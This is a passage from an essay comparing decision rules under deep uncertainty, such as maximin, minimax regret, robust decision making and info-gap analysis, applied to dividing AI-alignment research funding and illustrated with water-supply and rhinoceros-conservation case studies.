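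The result depends on how finely the planner divides the possibilities. Suppose the planner splits S1 (slow takeoff, visible faults) into one scenario where outside inspectors test new models and another where only the developers do, with the same payoffs in both. Each of the four scenarios now has a probability of 25 percent. Two of them favour oversight, which wins by 6.25 to 5 although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Equal probabilities work well for dice because symmetry determines what counts as one case, but a planner's list of scenarios has no such symmetry.

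### Maximin

Under Wald's maximin rule, the planner compares only worst outcomes. If one agenda must get everything, interpretability and AI-run research tie for best, because each removes at least 3 points, while oversight may remove only 1. The earlier division of 21 percent to oversight, 25 percent to interpretability and 54 percent to AI-run research removes 4.73 points in every scenario, which is the most that any division can guarantee.

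The planner needs no probabilities to find this portfolio. It is also an expected-value choice for someone whose probabilities are about 34, 23 and 43 percent, as the complete class theorem would lead us to expect. All three agendas tie at those probabilities, so the probabilities alone do not explain the choice of 21/25/54. They are also the least favourable probabilities a planner could face, because under any others at least one agenda has an expected value above 4.73.

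A maximin planner need not believe that S3 (fast takeoff) has a probability of 43 percent. The rule's main weakness is that the planner would choose the same portfolio if that probability were one in a million. More than half the money would go to the agenda that suits S3, and the planner would not move any of it in response to evidence that S3 is unlikely.

Diminishing returns brought expected value and info-gap robustness closer together, but they make maximin more lopsided. Under the square-root returns used earlier, the maximin portfolio gives 71 percent to AI-run research, 18 percent to interpretability and 11 percent to oversight. The money goes to S3 because the planner can achieve least there. This portfolio guarantees 7.5 points, and its expected value is also about 7.5, compared with 9.1 for the best portfolio.

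### Minimax regret

In 1951 Savage proposed comparing each outcome with the best outcome the planner could have achieved in the same scenario. The shortfall is the regret, and the planner chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best achievable payoffs in the example are 10, 9 and 7.

| Regret | S1 | S2 | S3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: oversight | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| B: interpretability | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
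| C: AI-run research | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

If oversight, interpretability and AI-run research get shares a, b and c, the regret is 6b + 7c in S1, 5a + 6c in S2 and 6a + 4b in S3. These are equal when the shares are 42, 31 and 27 percent, and the regret is then 3.75 in every scenario. No division has a smaller largest regret. Under the least favourable probabilities, the best choice in hindsight would average 8.47 points and every portfolio averages 4.73, so every portfolio has an average regret of 3.75, and its largest regret cannot be smaller than its average.

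| Rule | Portfolio (A/B/C) | Payoff in S1 | S2 | S3 | Expected value at the original probabilities | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100/0/0 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6.40 | 6 |
| Equal probabilities | 0/100/0 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5.30 | 6 |
| Maximin | 21/25/54 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 5.27 |
| Minimax regret | 42/31/27 | 6.25 | 5.25 | 3.25 | 5.35 | 3.75 |

Minimax regret gives oversight twice as much as maximin does, because neglecting oversight in S1 would miss the largest opportunity in the table. Under square-root returns, the split becomes 35/29/36 and has an expected value of 8.9 points out of a possible 9.1. A large funder would therefore lose little by minimising regret.

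However, regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a fourth agenda that would remove 9 points in S3 and nothing in S1 or S2. The minimax-regret planner gives it no money, but adding it to the list raises the best achievable payoff in S3 from 7 to 9. The share of money going to AI-run research therefore rises from 27 to 51 percent. If a reviewer then shows that the fourth agenda could never work, the planner has to return that share to 27 percent.

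### Regret in a model of safety compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan applies minimax regret to a related problem: how much compute a lab should devote to safety. The model covers a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. The lab starts with 50 percent of its compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to paying customers. A regulator can raise the safety share within two limits. In the main case, customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during takeoff, and no capability milestone may be delayed by more than 12 months.

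The regulator has to choose one constant division before knowing how safety research works. Gan sets out 13 possible safety technologies. In some, research is a quarter or half as productive as in the baseline. In others, safety knowledge loses some of its value as models get stronger, or danger continues after takeoff. Three include spillover, where work meant for safety also speeds up AI capabilities.

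Gan searches a grid of 11,804 divisions. For each technology, regret is the gap between the catastrophe probability under the chosen division and the lowest probability that a regulator who knew the technology could have reached on the same grid. In the ten technologies without spillover, regret is at most 0.15 percentage points at this budget.

Under full redeployment, where customers can use all the compute that capability research frees at the end of takeoff, the chosen division keeps 50 percent for capability research and gives 14.5 percent to safety. Spillover, where safety work also speeds up capabilities, raises this division's worst regret to 5.90 points. Customers then get better models sooner and lose less service, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could have given safety research a larger share. Learning whether spillover exists would cut the worst regret to zero, but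 learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it at 5.90. Regret calculations can therefore help a planner decide which question to investigate first.

Regret figures are a poor guide to how much danger remains. If danger continues at full strength after takeoff, the same division leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99.25 percent. Its regret in that case rounds to zero because no other affordable division on the grid does noticeably better. Gan also notes that differences in probability shrink near 100 percent, so a rule based on cumulative hazard could rank the divisions differently.

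The hazard figures are assumptions. Gan takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and builds the hazard functions to fit it. The results show how minimax regret behaves in such a model but are not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Sets of priors

The rules so far ignore what a planner does know about likelihood. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule, maxmin expected utility, that keeps some of this information. The planner collects every set of probabilities that seems reasonable into a larger set, C, and scores each option by its lowest expected value:

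V(q) = the minimum, over all p in C, of the expected payoff of q under p.

If C contains a single prior, this is ordinary expected value. If it contains every possible prior, the rule becomes maximin.

The rule can explain people's common choices in Ellsberg's urn, where 30 of 90 marbles are red and the rest are blue or yellow. A bet on red wins with a probability of one third. If the number of blue marbles could be anything from 0 to 60, the lowest probability of winning a bet on blue is zero. A bet on "blue or yellow" wins with a probability of two thirds, while the lowest probability of winning a bet on "red or yellow" is one third. The rule therefore ranks red above blue and "blue or yellow" above "red or yellow", which matches the common preferences.

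For the agendas, take the two forecasters from the discussion of averaging and add a third who expects a fast takeoff.

| Forecast for S1 / S2 / S3 | A: oversight | B: interpretability | C: AI-run research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6.2 |

With only the first two forecasts, oversight and interpretability tie at 4.9. The planner chooses a mixture of 21 percent oversight and 79 percent interpretability, which is worth 5.53 under both forecasts. Adding the third forecast changes the choice to 21/25/54, the maximin portfolio. A mixture of the three forecasts now reproduces the least favourable probabilities, under which every portfolio is worth 4.73, so no portfolio can guarantee more, and widening the set further would change nothing.

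Adding one forecaster therefore moves the planner from giving AI-run research nothing to giving it more than half the budget. Averaging the three forecasts would put oversight narrowly first, with 5.0. Mogensen and Thorstad object that maxmin expected utility gives the most extreme priors too much influence and neglects how an option does under moderate ones. They object similarly to a permissive rule allowing any option that is best under at least one prior in the set. Here each agenda is best under one forecast, so that rule would permit all three and would not help the funder choose.

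Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, adds that using a fixed set means being equally cautious in every decision. A person who would consider every possible chance of drawing a black ball when a billion dollars is at stake must, under this rule, do the same for a one-dollar bet.

### Wider sets for higher stakes

Hill's remedy is to use a nested family of sets of priors instead of a single set. The smallest set contains the priors that the planner thinks most credible, perhaps only one. Each larger set adds less credible priors, so fewer probability statements hold for every prior in it, but the planner can be more confident in those that do. Hill compares this to a scientific community, where a claim that every researcher accepts deserves much more confidence than one that only the leading scientists agree on. The planner should use a larger set when the stakes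 are higher.

The info-gap sets from earlier, in which a share α of the probability may be in the wrong place, are a nested family of this kind. Suppose the planner uses them with the maxmin rule. For a minor decision, the planner might set α at 0.1 and put everything into oversight, which then guarantees 5.86 points. Oversight gets everything for any α up to about 0.30. For a major decision, the planner might set α at 0.5 and choose the maximin portfolio, which is best for any α above about 0.33. This planner sets α according to the stakes and compares how much each portfolio guarantees, whereas an info-gap planner fixes the requirement and asks how large α can be while a portfolio still meets it.

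Hill's framework also works with a unanimity rule, under which one option ranks above another only if every prior in the set favours it. Oversight ranks above interpretability under this rule while α is below 0.18. For larger sets, the rule ranks neither above the other, so a funder who still has to spend the money needs some other reason to choose.

Hill also replies to the Dutch book argument, which assumes that the most someone would pay for a bet is also the least they would accept to sell it. Suppose a person knows only that an urn of 100 balls holds at least 10 black and 20 white ones. For a bet that pays $1 million if the next ball is black, they might pay at most $100,000 and ask at least $800,000. People who use a set of priors to price bets this way are safe from a Dutch book even though they have no single probability.

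One advantage for governments is that the method separates what experts believe from how cautious the public wants to be. Experts supply the nested sets, and officials decide how much confidence a decision needs. Climate scientists already report their findings in a suitable form. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) gives the example of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The best estimate is 3°C, and scientists have high confidence that a range of 2.5 to 4°C is likely, but only medium confidence that warming is very likely to stay below 5°C.

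*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) applies the approach to hurricane insurance. RMS, a leading modelling firm, averages 13 models of how often hurricanes reach the American coast. In some models, a quiet period in the 1970s and 1980s was caused by a natural cycle that could return. In others, it was caused by particles in the atmosphere, and these models predict more storms. The average hides this disagreement, and its value depends on which of many scoring methods is used to weight the models. There is too little data to resolve this, because British regulators want insurers to fail no more than once in 200 years and at most 120 years of usable records exist. Insurers who distrust the average multiply it by a number above one, which managers choose without any clear principle.

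Roussos and colleagues would replace that number with an explicit choice of confidence level. A wide range might deserve more confidence than a precise estimate, and the insurer would choose how wide a range to use based on the size of the possible loss. A funder comparing models of takeoff has a similar problem, but has no past takeoffs to score them against.

How large the sets should be is still the hardest question. Bradley argues in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* that most theories take the size as given, although a reasonable decision depends on getting it right. Using the stakes to set the size is only a partial answer for alignment. If every choice bears on a possible catastrophe, every choice calls for a very wide set, and the rule reduces to maximin again. The result can also depend on how a funder divides the decision. A large budget treated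 as one choice may have stakes high enough to justify 21/25/54, but if the funder approves the same money in a thousand small grants, each grant may seem minor enough to go to oversight.

### Robust decision making

Analysts at RAND developed robust decision making (RDM) around 2000. An analyst using RDM compares the options before considering probabilities, running each one through many simulated futures and looking for the conditions under which it fails.

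Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study in which Robalino and Robert Lempert asked when subsidies for energy-efficient technology are a useful addition to a carbon tax. They built a simulation of many different energy users whose decisions affect the economy and one another, and used it to compare a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two. They used data and theory to set a plausible range for each uncertain number in the model. There were far too many combinations of values to run, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 to represent the rest. Robalino and Lempert then identified the five numbers that mattered most to the decision, varied them, and calculated each policy's regret in every simulated future.

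Robalino and Lempert found that the combined policy can beat the tax alone if energy users differ in their preferences and either the new technologies offer increasing returns to scale or people learn about them by adopting them. They also mapped how probable severe climate damage would have to be to change the choice of policy, which is easier to discuss than its actual probability. In the last step of RDM, the analyst searches the full range of possibilities for counterexamples and uses any found to redesign the policies and repeat the analysis.

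The same loop works on the agenda table. Suppose the funder requires 3.5 points and first proposes spending everything on oversight. That plan fails if S3 is too likely. The funder then moves 42 percent of the money to AI-run research, which removes that weakness.

The analyst then varies the payoffs too. The portfolio removes exactly 3.5 points in S3, so it fails there if AI-run research is worth even slightly less than 7. An even split between oversight and AI-run research would still remove 3.5 points in every scenario if that payoff were only 6, but it lowers the expected value at the original estimates from 5.3 to 5.1. The funder can judge whether protection against that mistake is worth 0.2 points. No calculation so far has required a probability that AI-run research will be worth less than estimated.

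RDM doesn't include this last judgement, and its developers say that it "does not determine the best strategy". It also depends on a simulation that can produce the failures that matter, because a search over thousands of futures cannot find a threat that the simulation leaves out. Forecasters have built detailed models of when AI will reach various milestones, but somebody would still have to judge how each agenda affects the risk.

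### Is robust satisficing rational?

Defenders of info-gap theory and RDM advise preferring an option that does well enough across a wide range of possibilities. They may mean that such an option is the rational choice under deep uncertainty, or that people who look for such options tend to get better results. Either claim could be true without the other. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS), considers whether methods such as RDM define what makes an organisation's decision right.

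*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) argues that satisficing can be rational because of limits on what anyone can know about the world. Herbert Simon had recommended it as a concession to limited minds, since an ideal reasoner would still look for the best option. The paper's main example is a 17-year-old choosing a college. No amount of calculation will tell her which biologist is about to leave, or whether she will still care about biology in two years. If she invents probabilities for these things and maximises expected utility, she may only be deceiving herself. It makes more sense to ask which college would still be acceptable under the widest range of errors in what she expects.

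Schwartz and colleagues respond to the objection that judging one college more robust than another already requires probabilities. They say counting is enough. If Brown has three suitable biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown can lose more of them before the student runs out of teachers. But the count helps only if the three would not all leave together. If they share a laboratory that may close, three are no safer than one, and the student needs some idea of how likely the laboratory is to close. A funder who counts how many assumptions could fail before a portfolio misses its requirement has the same problem.

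Even if nobody can calculate a meaningful expected value, the argument does not show that robust satisficing is the right replacement. Maximin and minimax regret also need no probabilities, and they recommend different portfolios. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, Sniedovich complains that Schwartz and colleagues ignore existing research on robust optimisation, which addresses the same problem, and never explain how to decide what is good enough.

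Schwartz and colleagues are more convincing about cases where the best options are nearly equal. They cite the "principle of the flat maximum", according to which the differences between good options are often smaller than the uncertainty about them. Options that look equally good may still perform differently when things go wrong. This is true of the agendas under square-root returns. Equal thirds have an expected value of 8.9 points, compared with 9.1 for the best division, but remove 6.4 points in the worst scenario instead of 5.3. Someone who doubts the probabilities has good reason to prefer equal thirds.

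Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing as RDM's developers present it. They trace the appeal of robustness to the worry that a policy that is best under one's best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities the evidence allows. The natural response is to prefer a policy that does acceptably under more of those probabilities, which requires a measure of how large each part of the set is. If that measure is itself a probability, then by an argument of Savage's, averaging over the set yields one probability for each scenario, and the planner is back to expected value.

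Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that the share of the set in which a policy succeeds is its chance of success only if exactly one member of the set is correct, and that no member is correct when the evidence is too thin to support exact probabilities. They doubt that this will satisfy everyone. RDM's developers often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails when an analyst counts simulated futures instead of sets of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen. RDM studies usually count futures, so the objection that the method relies on hidden probabilities is strongest against RDM as analysts practise it.

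A planner who wants robustness could choose the option that is best under the most sets of probabilities, so robustness alone does not explain why the planner should settle for "good enough". Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two rules using voting theory, treating each set of probabilities as a voter. Choosing the option that is most often best resembles plurality voting, where each voter names one favourite, while robust satisficing resembles approval voting, where voters support every candidate they find acceptable.

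Under plurality voting, similar options can split the vote. If 60 percent of voters prefer a policy of taxes with subsidies and 40 percent prefer taxes alone, the combined policy wins. If the ballot has two versions of the combined policy, each may get 30 percent, and taxes alone win with 40 percent. Similarly, a funder who listed two similar interpretability programmes separately could make interpretability lose. Approval voting avoids this if what counts as acceptable does not depend on the list of options.

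That condition rules out regret, which RDM analysts normally use to define acceptable performance. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed threshold instead. They add that regret is zero when nothing could have prevented a catastrophe, even though the outcome is still catastrophic. Gan's division with a 99.25 percent chance of catastrophe is such a case. A fixed threshold would show that every affordable division is unacceptable, but it would not help the regulator choose among them.

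Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that this defence is incomplete. Approval voting may be better than plurality voting, but other voting methods that use no threshold could be better still. A planner who accepts any option that is good enough might also pick one that another option beats in every scenario. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisfactoriness as necessary but not sufficient, so that the planner can discard such options and choose among the rest on other grounds.

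### Does it work as a procedure?

The claim that robust satisficing is a good working procedure needs evidence about its results. Lempert and colleagues accept that the benefits of RDM need empirical testing. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the tools are too recent for anyone to observe the long-run effects of decisions made with them, and that existing studies examine how people use and perceive the tools. The poor record of conventional forecasting adds little support for robust satisficing, because it equally supports every other alternative to forecasting.

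Schwartz and colleagues offer some indirect support. They point out that a statistical model with many variables can fit the past almost perfectly and still predict worse than a simpler one, because it has partly fitted noise. This is a reason to distrust an elaborate expected-value model of takeoff, but RDM simulations can be just as elaborate. They also report that people who satisfice tend to be happier with their decisions than people who maximise, and that some evidence suggests they often decide better. Those findings concern individuals' personal choices, so they are weak evidence about institutions that divide research budgets.

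A funder therefore cannot justify robust satisficing by pointing to better long-run outcomes in AI policy. Managers of reservoirs and nature reserves learn within years or decades whether their plans have failed, so their fields offer a better chance to compare the methods.

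## What water planners found

Water companies have to decide on reservoirs and pipelines decades before they know how much rain will fall or how many people will need the water. Hipel and Ben-Haim's *Decision making in an uncertain world* (1999) brought info-gap models to this field. Technion's *Water Resource Engineering*, a bibliography of info-gap studies, lists later applications to floods, polluted groundwater and water mains in earthquake zones. Some of the studies apply rival methods to the same water system, so the methods can be compared directly.

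The standard method in England and Wales relies on probabilities. Companies forecast supply and demand at least 25 years ahead and add a safety margin called headroom. Korteling, Dessai and Kapelan (2012) explain in *Using Information-Gap Decision Theory for Water Resources Planning Under Severe Uncertainty* that analysts give each uncertain quantity a probability distribution, combine the distributions in a random simulation, and set the margin at a percentile chosen in advance. The company then looks for the cheapest measures that cover demand plus headroom. Korteling and colleagues object that planners often know too little about the tails of these distributions, where unexpected droughts lie.

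Other planners use expected costs more directly, investing until the last pound spent reduces expected losses by only a pound. *Risk, Robustness and Water Resources Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) points out that this rule may not make a water system robust to a changing climate.

### A robustness curve for a Cornish reservoir

Korteling and colleagues studied the Drift reservoir in Cornwall, which holds 1.2 billion litres and meets about 89 percent of demand around Penzance. They compared 81 options, including a larger reservoir, more water from the surrounding region, more efficient use, rainwater collection, and the reuse of water from baths and washing. Their model simulated the reservoir day by day for 25 years, using inflows recorded from 1962 to 1986 and adjusted for climate change.

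Eight of the uncertain quantities affected supply or demand, and the ninth was the price of electricity. The estimate for each was its central forecast. To build the nested sets, Korteling and colleagues moved all nine in the harmful direction together, each by a tenth of its assumed range per level. Level 10 was therefore the edge of the range that the standard method assumes. Beyond level 10, four quantities kept getting worse: the effect of climate change on inflow, its effect on demand, changes in the catchment, and growth in water use. The assumed range for growth was 10 percent either way, so at level 14 growth alone would put demand 14 percent above the forecast.

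They measured the risk of shortage by multiplying the probability that the reservoir would fall below its drought curve by the average shortfall in megalitres. The drought curve is the lowest acceptable volume for the time of year. A lower score is better, so the requirement here is a maximum. An option fails completely when the reservoir runs dry.

| Option | Level at which it fails |
|---|---|
| Efficiency alone, or rainwater collection alone | about 5 or 6 |
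| 200 megalitres of extra reservoir | just under 10 |
| Efficiency in half of homes, plus extra regional water | about 12 |
| Greywater in half of homes, plus extra regional water | about 14 |
| Rainwater and greywater in three-quarters of homes | about 14 |
| 300 or 400 megalitres of extra reservoir | above 10 |

To find an option's robustness, the planner chooses the highest acceptable shortage score and finds the level at which the option reaches it. The curve for 200 megalitres of extra reservoir crosses the curve for rainwater and greywater systems in three-quarters of homes at a score of about 60, just below level 10. If the highest acceptable score is 50, the household systems are more robust. If it is slightly above 60, the larger reservoir is more robust. If it is much higher, the household systems are more robust again, because the reservoir runs dry soon after the curves cross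 and the household systems last about four levels longer.

The standard method would not have shown most of this. It sets headroom from futures up to about level 5, where most of the options perform reasonably well, and the differences appear only beyond that level. However, the curves do not show whether a level-14 future is plausible enough to justify paying to prepare for it.

The choice also depends heavily on the requirement. The local company had promised to impose a hosepipe ban no more than once in 20 years. Only the reservoir expansions kept the water from falling below the drought curve more often than that. If customers accepted a ban once in 10 years, many water-saving measures would also qualify, and three of them could tolerate much larger errors than the 200-megalitre expansion before the reservoir ran dry. The ranking of the alignment agendas was just as sensitive to the requirement,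 but a water company can at least ask its customers which requirement they prefer.

Korteling and colleagues then added cost, carbon emissions, environmental impact, reliance on regional water and social acceptability. The reservoir expansions now ranked low unless the weights favoured water availability. At level 5, most of the top-ranked options were combinations of household measures. At level 10, only five options still worked, and the need for water outweighed most other considerations.

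Moving every quantity in the harmful direction saves much computing, but it is safe only if that combination is the worst. For one plan, Korteling and colleagues also tested random combinations, and all the results fell between the worst-case and best-case curves. They still caution that a different option might rank best if supply and demand varied in other patterns.

### Comparing info-gap with other methods

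In *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, Roach, Kapelan and colleagues tested these two methods on a water zone in Sussex, in south-east England. The options were 50-year building plans that combined measures such as a new reservoir, desalination and the reuse of treated sewage. River flows and demand were uncertain, so the team combined 72 flow scenarios with four demand scenarios, which gave 288 possible futures.

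They based the requirement on past performance. When they modelled the existing system using the previous 50 years of flows, supply fell short on 20 of 18,263 days, by 388 megalitres in total. Multiplying the share of days with a shortfall by the total shortfall gives a score of 0.425. Customers had found this service acceptable, so a plan passed a scenario if it scored 0.425 or lower.

Robust optimization, the rival method, uses a search algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters plans to find those that pass the most scenarios at each cost. For info-gap, Roach and colleagues generated 28,000 plans at random. They ranked the scenarios by severity and tested each plan first at the median flow and demand. If it passed, they tested it on the scenarios ranked next to the median, and continued outwards until it failed along every path. A plan's robustness was the share of the 288 scenarios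 it had passed by then.

The info-gap plans cost more at every level of robustness, and needed more than £60 million to reach just 2 percent. Roach and colleagues attribute this partly to how the scenarios are ranked. One scenario may have a moderate total shortfall that comes early, before the new works are ready, while another has a larger shortfall that comes late. A cheap plan can fail the first and pass the second. Info-gap stops at the first failure, so passing the second scenario doesn't count toward the plan's robustness.

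Part of this result follows from how the two methods score plans. Info-gap counts only the successes it can reach from the starting point, while robust optimization counts them all, so no plan can score higher under info-gap than under robust optimization. Reaching a given score therefore costs at least as much under info-gap, provided the robust optimization search has found the cheapest plans. The higher price does not show that the info-gap plans would waste money in practice.

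The two methods also produced different construction plans. Among plans with a robustness above 60 percent, info-gap regularly selected a large reservoir at the start, with a capital cost of £47.8 million. Robust optimization usually started with a £36.7 million scheme to reuse treated sewage and added smaller sources later. Plans from both methods added more water, and added it sooner, than the local company's own plan. Roach and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they planned for a longer period than the company's 25 years.

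They also tested the objection that info-gap depends on its starting point. Moving the start from the median to the upper or lower quartile of severity hardly changed the best plans, especially at high robustness, because a plan that passes most scenarios will cover all three starting points. This is somewhat reassuring, but all the flow scenarios came from one climate project and all the demand scenarios from one company's forecasts. Swapping the probabilities of slow and fast takeoff, which nearly eliminated the robustness of oversight, is a much harsher test.

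Matrosov, Woods and Harou compared info-gap with robust decision making (RDM) in London. According to the abstract of their 2013 paper, reproduced by Technion, they tested 20 portfolios of new infrastructure against uncertain river flows, demand and energy prices. They judged the portfolios on reliability, cost, energy use, environmental flows and how far water storage might fall. For the info-gap sets, they moved monthly flow factors away from their median at fixed intervals, according to Roach and colleagues.

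The two methods at first led to different portfolio recommendations. Info-gap concentrated on the most harmful and most favourable combinations, while RDM sampled many futures in between. Matrosov, Woods and Harou concluded that planners should use both, because the details of either method can skew the results towards particular plans.

Analysts also applied info-gap and RDM to climate policy in 2012, comparing paths for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might change abruptly past some threshold. Roach and colleagues note that the info-gap sets combined an ellipsoid with intervals, and that the two methods led to different best options. The overall recommendations were still similar.

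### How the definition of robustness changes the choice

These disagreements could come from the search for plans, the choice of futures or the definition of robustness. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) separates these three factors in a study of water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. Utilities there decide, among other things, how high the risk of failure should be before they restrict demand (Reed and Herman, 2016, *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*).

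Herman and colleagues found that the methodological choices led to substantially different plans, and that some common definitions of robustness ranked plans in undesirable ways. They recommend searching for good plans instead of starting with a fixed list, and using sensitivity analysis to find which uncertainties matter most. They also advise asking the people affected to set a minimum standard for each thing they care about.

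McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics*, offer an explanation for such disagreements by dividing the calculation of robustness into three steps. The analyst first decides what to record for each scenario: the performance, the regret, or only whether the option meets a threshold. The analyst then chooses which scenarios count, such as all of them or only the worst. Finally, the analyst combines the results into one number, for example by averaging them or measuring how much they vary.

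McPhail and colleagues applied 11 measures to three cases: 72 plans for water supply in Adelaide, 19 ways to operate Lake Como in Italy, and 11 plans for a hypothetical Dutch river called the Waas. Lake Como's operators have to balance the needs of farmers, who benefit from a full lake in summer, against the greater risk of floods when the lake is full. McPhail and colleagues left out info-gap because it is local and assumes that all the uncertain factors grow at the same rate.

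McPhail and colleagues calculated how often each pair of measures ranked two plans in the same order. Two random rankings would agree about half the time.

| Measures compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: floods | Como: irrigation | Waas: damage | Waas: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and equal probabilities | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
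| Maximin and maximax (best outcome only) | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

In the Waas case, a planner who considered only the best outcome would rank most plans in the same order as one who considered only the worst (maximin). In Adelaide, maximin agreed with the other rules less often than a random ranking would. A measure of a very different property, how sharply a plan's results cluster around their centre, agreed with the equal-probability rule on only 9 percent of the Adelaide pairs, almost reversing that rule's ranking.

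Whether two measures agree depends on the options being ranked as well as on the measures. If one plan beats another in every scenario, McPhail and colleagues expect any two measures to rank them in the same order. By contrast, each of the three alignment agendas is best in a different scenario, and maximin and minimax regret disagree on the order of every pair.

A funder can therefore check whether the choice of rule matters before arguing about it. Two interpretability projects may succeed and fail in mostly the same scenarios, so most rules would probably rank them in the same order. The rule matters more when the funder divides money between interpretability and AI-run research.

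McPhail and colleagues took the Lake Como policies from a 2016 study by Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti, who also worked on the later paper. Giuliani and Castelletti had compared five classic rules, including maximin, minimax regret and equal probabilities. They concluded that a rule that doesn't fit the decision maker's preferences can make a system look worse than it is. Someone who has not decided how cautious to be cannot calculate which rule is right for them.

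### What carries over to research funding

Water planners can check their simulation model against measured flows, and they plan to a service standard that customers understand. An alignment funder has no series of past outcomes, no tested model of how research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and no accepted equivalent of a service standard. The same formulas will still produce a precise robustness score for an alignment portfolio, but the score will be no more reliable than the guesses in the payoff table.

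Water planners also usually know which direction is harmful, since less rain and more demand make every plan worse. Takeoff speed isn't like this, because a faster takeoff hurts oversight but favours AI-run research. The Sussex study shows that even in water planning, ranking scenarios by severity can fail when each scenario is a 50-year sequence of wet and dry periods. A funder with a short list of scenarios should test every portfolio in all of them, which takes little effort and removes the need to rank them.

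Some water studies combine probabilities with info-gap. *An info-gap approach to the reliability of reservoir supplies* (Hall, Murgatroyd and Ben-Haim, 2024) starts from the estimated probability distribution of inflows to Egypt's High Aswan Dam and builds nested sets of distributions around it, much as the earlier example did with scenario probabilities. It then calculates how wrong the distribution can be before the chance of keeping the reservoir above a critical level becomes too low. Releasing less water makes the system much more robust to moderate errors, but the benefit fades quickly when the errors are large.

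In a 2010 study of English flood risk, Hine and Hall treated natural variation in floods statistically and used info-gap analysis for their doubts about the statistical model. Funders could similarly give probabilities to questions with a forecasting record, such as when AI will reach the next coding milestone, and use info-gap sets or plain scenarios for questions without one, such as whether models will hide their aims.

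The advice to search for plans also applies to alignment research. A fixed list of single agendas, for example, would leave out mixtures that can protect better than any one agenda. The benefit of searching may be small when there are few options. In Sussex, the search algorithm found several good plans that were missing from the random list, but the list affected the results less than Roach and colleagues had expected.

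The comparisons in Cornwall, Sussex and London tested plans in simulated futures, so they cannot show whether companies that used info-gap later provided better service. One scheme that both methods favoured in Sussex, a new river intake with a small reservoir, was in use by 2015. But the company had chosen it with the standard method, so its performance is weak evidence about the alternatives. Utilities have also used info-gap for real decisions. In California, EBMUD used it to compare ways of tunnelling new pipes to an island. The island has about 75,000 customers, and its four existing mains could break in an earthquake. A 2014 paper by Cicala and Irias, also in Technion's bibliography, reports that the results prompted discussion of how much protection was enough. That discussion helped the planning process, but only an earthquake would show how well the pipes hold up.

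Even a direct test would take a long time. Suppose a company promises to impose a hosepipe ban no more than once in 20 years on average, and that each year's risk is independent. If the risk is exactly 1 in 20 each year, the company has a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a ban. If the risk is twice that, the chance is 35 percent. Ten years without a ban would be weak evidence that the plan is as safe as promised, and even weaker evidence for the method that produced it.

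## What conservation biologists found

Conservation biologists face a problem closer to the alignment funder's. Extinction is irreversible, budgets are small, and experts often guess the numbers because nobody has measured them. Biologists know more about the threats than alignment funders do, because they can observe poaching and logging directly. For the Sumatran rhinoceros, analysts compared info-gap and expected-value analyses of the same decision, and managers tried the plan with the highest expected value.

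### The Sumatran rhinoceros

By the mid-1980s only a few small groups of Sumatran rhinos survived, scattered from Burma to Java. *Managing critically endangered species* (Maguire, Seal and Brussard, 1987) used a decision tree to compare ways of saving them. Captive breeding had the highest expected utility.

Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005), in *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, revisited the decision with a smaller table loosely based on the original. They chose the probabilities from their reading of the literature and assigned the utilities by judgement to illustrate the method. Each utility is the chance that the population survives for 30 years, given the cause of its decline.

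| Cause of decline | Probability | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 10% | 30% | 25% | 90% |
| Loss of habitat | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Demographic accidents | 50% | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| Disease | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Expected chance of survival | | 9.5% | 14% | 19.5% |

Demographic accidents are runs of bad luck, such as several deaths in one year or a generation of only males, that can wipe out a small population. They are the most probable cause of extinction, but captive breeding hardly helps against them. Nearly half of the expected value of captive breeding comes from the poaching scenario, which has a probability of only 10 percent.

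Regan and colleagues let every probability and every utility err by up to a fraction α of its estimate, with the probabilities still adding up to one. At α = 0.2, a utility of 90 percent could fall to 72, and the probability of demographic accidents could rise from 50 percent to 60. All three options do worst under demographic accidents, so the worst case makes those more probable and everything else less so. It also shrinks every utility by the same fraction, which lowers the scores without changing their order. In percentage points, the worst-case chances of survival are

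- captive breeding: (1 − α)(19.5 − 18.5α)
- new reserve: (1 − α)(14 − 5α)
- translocation: (1 − α)(9.5 − 4.5α)

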